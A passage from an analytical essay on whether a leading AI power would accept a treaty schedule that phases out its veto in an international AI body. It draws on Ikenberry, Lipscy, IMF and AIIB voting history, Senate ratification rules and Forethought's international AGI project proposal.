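Rivals would also look at what the United States has done recently. On 7 January 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering withdrawal from 66 international bodies, 31 of them in the United Nations system. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) described them as contrary to American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty. The administration objected that many of them promoted "global governance", according to JURIST's *Trump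 orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026). A body with power over American AI companies would be open to the same objection.

*Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026) orders government agencies to carry out the withdrawals as soon as possible. For UN bodies, this means ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. The list includes the UN climate convention, the International Law Commission and the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which states report their arms transfers. More withdrawals could follow, because the president was still reviewing further findings when the memorandum was issued.

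The list of 66 is less damning than its length suggests, because many of the entries are small or advisory, such as the International Cotton Advisory Committee, and some are UN offices rather than treaty organisations. It does not include the IMF or the World Bank, where the United States can veto important decisions, or the IAEA, where it has a reserved place on the board. This fits the idea that the United States stays where it has privileges, which would be a bad sign for a schedule designed to remove them. But these three organisations are also more useful to it than most of those on the list. And the United States chose to leave the climate convention even though it could block decisions there, since they are taken by consensus.

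Rivals may be more troubled by how often American policy changes. In 2025 the United States decided to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, for the third time, as NE Global's *U.S. plans to exit dozens of international organizations* (2026) noted. A ten-year schedule that began in January 2029 would run through two full presidential terms and into a third, and one president who thought the treaty was a mistake might be enough to end it. The transfer of the Panama Canal shows that several administrations in a row can keep such a promise, but it didn't require the United States to give up control of a technology that was growing more valuable every year.

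### If rivals wait for the votes to fall

If rivals do believe the schedule, they may have a reason to wait before joining. Suppose that keeping to the body's training limits sets a rival back 10 points a year. Its influence is worth 5 points a year while the leader has a veto and 25 afterwards, and the veto ends after five years. If the rival joins at once, it loses 25 points in the first five years and gains 75 in the next five, for a net gain of 50. If it waits until the veto ends, it gains 75 over the same ten years. The leader would then have given up its privilege without getting the early cooperation it wanted in return.

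The body could make waiting less attractive by giving late joiners fewer votes. If a late joiner's influence were worth only 12 points a year, the rival would gain just 10 points by waiting, compared with 50 by joining at once. The body might struggle to keep this rule if the rival was China and the body badly needed China to join in the sixth year. China could then demand full votes as a condition of joining.

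Alternatively, the leader's surrendered votes could go only to states that have kept to the training limits. But if the leader kept any votes that no one had qualified for, it would have an incentive to accuse its rivals of cheating. Giving those votes to the other compliant members would be better, because the leader's weight would still fall on schedule. Rivals that stayed out would then see the votes go to other states, possibly the leader's allies.

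States that had already joined could wait too. A member that expected to outvote the leader in the sixth year might delay a budget or an inspection agreement in the fifth, while the leader would have a strong reason to rush through long contracts and appointments before its veto ended. The treaty could limit that rush by making contracts and appointments from the veto years expire within, for example, six months of the veto's end. Delay is harder to prevent because a member can usually find a plausible reason for wanting more time. If AI is advancing quickly, even one year of delay could leave the most capable models without agreed limits.

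## Whether the leading state would accept the schedule

A believable schedule is useless if the leading state refuses to sign it, and a state that can build advanced AI alone is free to refuse. But powerful states have sometimes accepted rules that limit their own future freedom of action, which political scientists call self-binding. The best-known explanation is in *After Victory* (Ikenberry 2000), a study of how leading states rebuilt international order after major wars.

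### Why a state at its peak might limit itself

Ikenberry considers a state that has won a war and suddenly become much more powerful. It can dominate the others, abandon them and go home, or build an order that they will support. He thinks leading states have had good reasons to build one. Their advantage will eventually shrink, and until then working with willing partners is easier than forcing others to comply. But weaker states fear that the leader will dominate or desert them, so they cooperate willingly only if it accepts limits on its power. The leader gives up some gains now, but the rules it writes at its strongest can keep working in its favour after it has declined, because institutions are hard to undo once states have built their policies around them.

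The bargain is easier to strike when the leader is far ahead, because it can concede more and the others have more to fear. Ikenberry also thinks democracies can bind themselves more firmly than other states. After 1815, a proposed security guarantee failed mainly because the monarchies involved could not make binding commitments. In 1919 a bargain was within reach, but Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness helped prevent it. In 1945 the United States had an enormous lead and democratic partners, and it led the creation of the IMF, the World Bank, the United Nations and NATO.

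A leader that wants little from others has less reason to limit itself. Ikenberry's *Is American Multilateralism in Decline?* (2003) uses this point to explain why the United States built a joint alliance in Europe but made separate pacts with Japan and South Korea. The United States was dominant in East Asia but had fewer ambitions there, so it saw less need to give up freedom of action. A state that could build advanced AI with little foreign help would likewise have less reason to accept the schedule.

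Even in Europe the United States gave up little. It kept the right to use force elsewhere, and escape clauses, weighted votes and vetoes protected it in the main postwar institutions. It later wanted the UN Security Council to be able to veto cases before the International Criminal Court. The court's founding treaty didn't give the Council that power, and the Bush administration rejected the treaty. A declining veto would start out like the agreements the United States has accepted but become more like the court's treaty as the veto weakened.

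### Whether such limits bind the leader

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, doubts that institutions can limit a dominant state's power. *Institutionalized Disagreement*, an exchange of letters between Jervis, Nau and Schweller the following year, quotes his main objection. An institution controlled by strong states can bind weak states but not strong ones, and an institution independent of strong states has no means of binding them. Schweller thinks Western states stayed on good terms after the Cold War because they trusted American intentions, not because institutions restrained American power.

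Ikenberry agrees with the realist Kenneth Waltz that "strong states use institutions, as they interpret laws, in ways that suit them". When the International Court of Justice ruled against American intervention in Nicaragua, for example, the United States moved to end the court's jurisdiction over it. But he argues that realists underestimate the disadvantages of acting alone. They also have trouble explaining why the United States proposed the League of Nations, the United Nations and the Bretton Woods institutions when it was most powerful.

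The invasion of Iraq tested both views. The Bush administration took its case to the United Nations in September 2002, which Ikenberry interprets as a sign that it saw drawbacks to acting alone. It then went to war without explicit authorisation. Ikenberry concedes that such drawbacks do not always restrain an utterly determined president. He still expected no basic turn away from multilateralism, but his *Reflections on After Victory* (2019) describes the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order.

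In his letter, Robert Jervis defends institutions on different grounds. He accepts that they are too weak to stop a major power that has decided to break the rules, but argues that they can influence what it wants and can do long before then. West Germany never built nuclear weapons partly because NATO met many of its needs for security and status. Similarly, a leading state whose companies had run their models in foreign data centres for ten years might find it hard to leave an AI body. But Jervis thinks the United States can resist much of this influence, and such slow effects would help little if the leader pulled far ahead in two or three years.

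If the realists are right, the leader risks little by signing, because it can ignore the schedule later. Rivals would expect this and give it little in return. A leader following Ikenberry's reasoning would want strict rules and strong enforcement, because it would expect to need protection after losing its lead. Rivals would therefore have more reason to trust a leader that asked for tough penalties, including on itself, than one that offered a generous decline in its votes with no enforcement.

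### When institutions adjust to new powers

Before signing, the leading state would also want to know how hard others could press it for votes if it refused. Lipscy argues in *Renegotiating the World Order* that this depends on their alternatives. Many organisations and governments can give development aid, so a dissatisfied member of a development bank can credibly threaten to go elsewhere. The bank must then adjust or risk becoming irrelevant. Emergency lending to governments works better through one global body, which can monitor every economy, raise money quickly and take the blame for unpopular conditions. Its dissatisfied members have nowhere else to go, so it can resist change and survive.

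Lipscy mainly compares the World Bank and the IMF. In the early 1980s Japan began campaigning in both for votes in line with its economy, more Japanese staff and recognition of its approach to development. It threatened to withhold contributions and achieved its aims much faster at the Bank. An earlier article, *Explaining Institutional Change*, tests the theory on the same two organisations, using features they have in common.

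By one of Lipscy's measures, which divides a country's share of IMF votes by its share of world GDP, Germany, Italy and Japan were still underrepresented more than half a century after losing the Second World War. The UN Security Council has been even slower to change. In 2010 Japan and Germany together paid about 20 percent of the UN's regular budget, while China paid 3.2 percent and Russia 1.6 percent. Of the four, only China and Russia had permanent seats.

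Members that can leave an organization do not always get their way. Brazil failed to win a permanent seat on the League of Nations Council in 1926, left the League, and never returned. In 1984 the United States demanded that UNESCO's largest contributors have more say over its decisions. UNESCO refused, and the United States left for nearly twenty years. The American case is a warning for any AI body because the strongest member used its ability to leave to demand more influence.

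China's experience also fits the theory less well than Japan's. China has roughly 6 percent of the votes at both organisations, so it has not done noticeably better at the Bank than at the IMF. Instead, it has used its outside options by creating new organisations. Hallaert's *The Tragedy of International Organizations in a World Order in Turmoil* describes how China sought a larger role in the Asian Development Bank, met American resistance and founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). Hallaert also argues that the United States blocked the latest realignment at the IMF largely to limit China's influence. A member with good outside options may still not gain votes if the leading state regards it as a strategic threat.

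By delaying, a leader can avoid the concession altogether. Before the IMF's 1990 review, Japan's quota share was 3.3 percentage points below its formula-based share. The members raised Japan to joint second place with Germany, but later in the decade the gap was larger than before the review. According to Hallaert, it eventually closed because Japan's weight in the world economy fell. An American government might hope that China's AI industry will likewise lose ground.

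### Which type an AI body would be

How well an AI body could resist change would depend on what it did. States could easily replace one that published testing standards or offered training, and China already has an alternative, WAICO. A body that verified limits on AI everywhere would be harder to replace, because a second inspectorate with half the members could not give the same assurance. Under Lipscy's theory, such a body would be slow to change its voting rules, as the Security Council has been.

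Bargaining over a body that built AGI would depend on who else could build it. The United States can develop advanced AI by itself, and China is close enough to try. Most other states cannot. Forethought suggests that they could gain an alternative by starting a joint programme, which it calls an "Airbus for AGI", or by buying as many chips as possible and using them only in an international project. Under Forethought's own plan, they would lose these alternatives after signing the treaty, because members would stop training the most advanced models outside the body. The smaller members could then press for more votes only by threatening to give up the benefits of membership, so they would need the schedule in the original treaty.

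Some allies have more bargaining power because their companies supply the leader. The Netherlands could restrict exports of ASML's machines, and Taiwan could restrict exports of TSMC's chips. But Forethought would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, so only the Netherlands would have a founder's vote. Both also depend on the United States. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence. These allies could probably win some concessions, but they could not safely demand large ones.

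### What the leader would gain and lose

The most obvious gain for the United States is sharing costs. Forethought expected the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. With 52 percent of the equity, the United States would pay $520 billion of that, or about $580 billion if countries in good standing received their 10 percent free and the other investors covered it. But Forethought wants the project's training runs to be three or even ten times as large as they would otherwise be. At three times the size, the United States would contribute about $1.6 to $1.7 trillion. That is more than it would spend on the smaller run alone, though it would get a much larger project.

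Better access to chips may be worth more. Members could promise the project first claim on the most advanced chips, or refuse to sell them to anyone else. They could also persuade ASML and TSMC to expand production. Forethought expects an international project to attract foreign researchers who would not want to help one country dominate the world, and some Americans reluctant to work for a purely national one.

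By accepting the schedule, the leading state would give other governments less reason to steal its models, sabotage its data centres or race to build their own. It would also gain protection if another state overtook it, because the same limits would then constrain the new leader, provided that it obeyed them.

In return, the leader would give up sole control of the technology, part of the profits and some of its secrecy. Decisions would take longer, which is a real disadvantage when its lead is only months. The schedule would add a risk, because the leader would have to trust the other members once it lost its veto.

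The United States has already faced a version of this choice. Wade and Vestergaard (2015), in *Why is the IMF at an impasse, and what can be done*, describe an idea for getting around the congressional delay at the IMF. Other members' quota increases would take effect first, bringing the American voting share below the 15 percent needed for a veto. The other members would promise not to raise any matter requiring 85 percent of the votes until the American share had recovered. Many of the Fund's directors and staff thought the United States would never agree. A simple majority could have cancelled the promise, and the other members could then have changed the IMF's treaty over American objections.

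### Which beliefs would make the exchange pay

The table compares these gains and losses in a hypothetical case. Staying outside the body is worth 100 points to the leader if it keeps its lead and 40 if a rival overtakes it. The last column shows how high the leader must estimate its chance of being overtaken before joining becomes the better choice.

| Terms of membership | Value if the lead lasts | Value if a rival overtakes the leader | Joining pays if the chance of being overtaken is above |
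|---|---|---|---|
| Basic schedule, strong protection for minorities | 85 | 70 | 33% |
| Slower schedule, strong protection | 90 | 70 | 25% |
| Basic schedule, weak protection | 85 | 50 | 60% |
| Basic schedule, strong protection, but only an even chance that the new leader obeys | 85 | 55 | 50% |

A leader that expects to fall behind and become a minority should therefore ask for a slow decline and strong protection for minorities. Protection matters more in this example. A slower schedule lowers the required chance from 33 to 25 percent, while weak protection raises it to 60 percent. The last row shows the commitment problem from the leader's side. An American government that thought China would ignore the rules after taking the lead would see little value in the insurance.

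A leader that is certain of staying ahead gets 100 points alone and at most 90 in the body, so it has no reason to join on these terms. Pressure from others could change that. If suppliers could delay its work enough to reduce the value of going alone from 100 to 80, it would join even if it had no fear of being overtaken. Forethought argues that threats against the United States might not need to be very credible, because its plan leaves the United States in control of most decisions. A decline schedule would require the leader to give up more control, so the threats behind it would have to be more credible.

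Forethought also suggests that the case for joining an international project depends on how important American leaders expect AI to be. If they expected it to be about as important as electricity or the internet, sharing costs would be a relatively strong reason to join. If they expected an intelligence explosion, they would accept much higher costs, but other countries would also threaten more extreme measures to avoid being left out. Forethought thinks an international project is more likely in the second case. That doesn't make a decline schedule more likely, because a government that expected to control an intelligence explosion might also expect its lead to become permanent.

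A leader that expected the important decisions to come early could also accept late cuts easily, because they would cost it nothing.

### Where Washington stands

In late 2026, the United States opposes the kind of body that could have such a schedule. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The withdrawals of January 2026 were consistent with that position.

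The administration's main recent initiative on AI safety is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six American companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord shows that the administration will ask companies for some restraint, but it is an agreement between a government and companies and gives other states no votes.

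The United States and China have been able to agree on narrow subjects. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to accept inspections or share authority over its companies, so the agreement is weak evidence that either would accept a body with power over AI training.

A new president could change course. Ikenberry argued in 2003 that American power made the passing views of a few senior officials unusually important, because other states put less pressure on the United States. But the Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can block one even if the president supports it. In March 1920 the Senate voted 49 to 35 for the Treaty of Versailles, which established the League of Nations, but the treaty fell seven votes short. The Panama Canal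 treaties each passed 68 to 32 in 1978, with one vote to spare.

The United States could join an AI body more easily through an ordinary law or an executive agreement than through a treaty. Congress approved American membership of the IMF and the World Bank in 1945 through an ordinary law, which needs simple majorities in both houses, though Senate rules now often require 60 votes to end debate. The United States joined INTELSAT in 1964 by executive agreement, without a Senate vote on a treaty. Rivals might value a treaty more, since the Senate vote would show that the schedule had support in both parties.

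Even a treaty that passed the Senate might not last, because presidents have often withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. Congress can make withdrawal harder, as it did in December 2023 when it barred the president from leaving NATO without either the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A similar law for an AI body would give rivals some protection against a change of president, though a later Congress could repeal it.

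### If China were the leading state

China would face the same choice if it took the lead, but it would need less from American allies. It cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, and American export controls limit its access to TSMC's best chips. If it overtook the United States anyway, it would presumably have found substitutes. The Netherlands and Taiwan would then have little to offer in exchange for votes. The United States would have its own strong AI industry and little reason to accept a Chinese majority.

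Ikenberry's theory also implies that China's promises would be harder to believe. *Power and liberal order* (Ikenberry, 2005) argues that open debate and the rule of law make American policy relatively predictable and give foreign governments a chance to influence it. China's closed political system offers fewer such chances. China could probably approve a treaty more easily than the United States, but its legislature would be unlikely to stop the leadership from abandoning one. One reason not to rely too heavily on this difference is that the United States has switched between isolation and engagement, and between protection and free trade, while remaining a democracy, as Schweller points out in his reply to Nau.

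China's record as a founder of development banks suggests that it would accept some dilution but try to keep a veto. When the AIIB opened in 2016, China had about 26 percent of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions, which needed 75 percent. Shi Yaobin, then a deputy finance minister, had said that new members could gradually dilute China's share. Membership has roughly doubled since, but China still has about 26 percent because most of the new members took small stakes. At the New Development Bank, by contrast, China apparently wanted partners badly enough to accept equal votes with Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa, although its economy was larger than theirs combined.

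If China led in AI, it would also have trouble reconciling extra votes with its demand for an equal footing. It has long argued that other states wrote the world's rules when China was absent. A former chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, quoted by Hallaert, recalled Chinese officials making this point in every conversation about international standards. Smaller states could make the same argument against a Chinese privilege in AI. Embarrassment over this inconsistency might persuade China to accept an end date, but it has not led China to give up its UN veto.

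### Terms a leader might accept

A leader would most readily give up votes while keeping its veto, as the United States has done at the IMF. In Forethought's plan, the United States could let its share of the votes fall from 52 percent to a permanent floor of 35 percent. Rivals could believe this promise fairly easily, because the leader would have little reason to break it. But they would gain only an end to American control over ordinary decisions, and a rival that wanted the veto to end would be unlikely to join for that.

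A slower decline is the next easiest concession. If the leader gave up two points a year instead of four, its veto over decisions that need two thirds would end in the tenth year instead of the fifth. The United States could then block a hostile majority on those decisions for five more years. Rivals would face five more years in which the leader could pull ahead, and at least one more presidential election before the veto ended.

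The leader might give up its general veto sooner if it kept one over a few vital subjects, such as inspections of its own laboratories. The loss of credibility depends heavily on which subjects it keeps. A veto over the disclosure of military secrets would leave much of the schedule intact, but a veto over all inspections would exempt the laboratories with the most capable models, so rivals could not check whether the leader was obeying the limits.

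The leader would probably also want the cuts to its votes to stop if a rival broke the training limits. This is reasonable in principle, since the leader would be giving up votes in return for its rivals' restraint. But if the leader alone could decide whether a rival had cheated, it could stop the cuts whenever it liked. Leaving that decision to an independent panel would make the condition more credible, though the Senate might refuse to let foreign experts decide when the United States loses votes.

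A right to withdraw seems almost unavoidable, and rivals would have to assume that the leader might use it. A long notice period and a law requiring Congress to approve withdrawal would reduce the damage. The leader would find these restrictions easier to accept if the same notice period applied to its rivals.

Replacing the leader's veto with protection for any sizeable minority would reduce credibility the least. For example, any three states with 25 percent of the votes between them could be allowed to block a major decision. When the American share reached 32 percent in the fifth year of the faster schedule, the United States could no longer block a decision alone but could still block one with any two allies. China could use the same rule from the first day if it had 10 percent of the votes and found two partners with another 15 percent between them. The body would pass fewer decisions,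 so the rule would be safe only if large training runs needed the members' permission.
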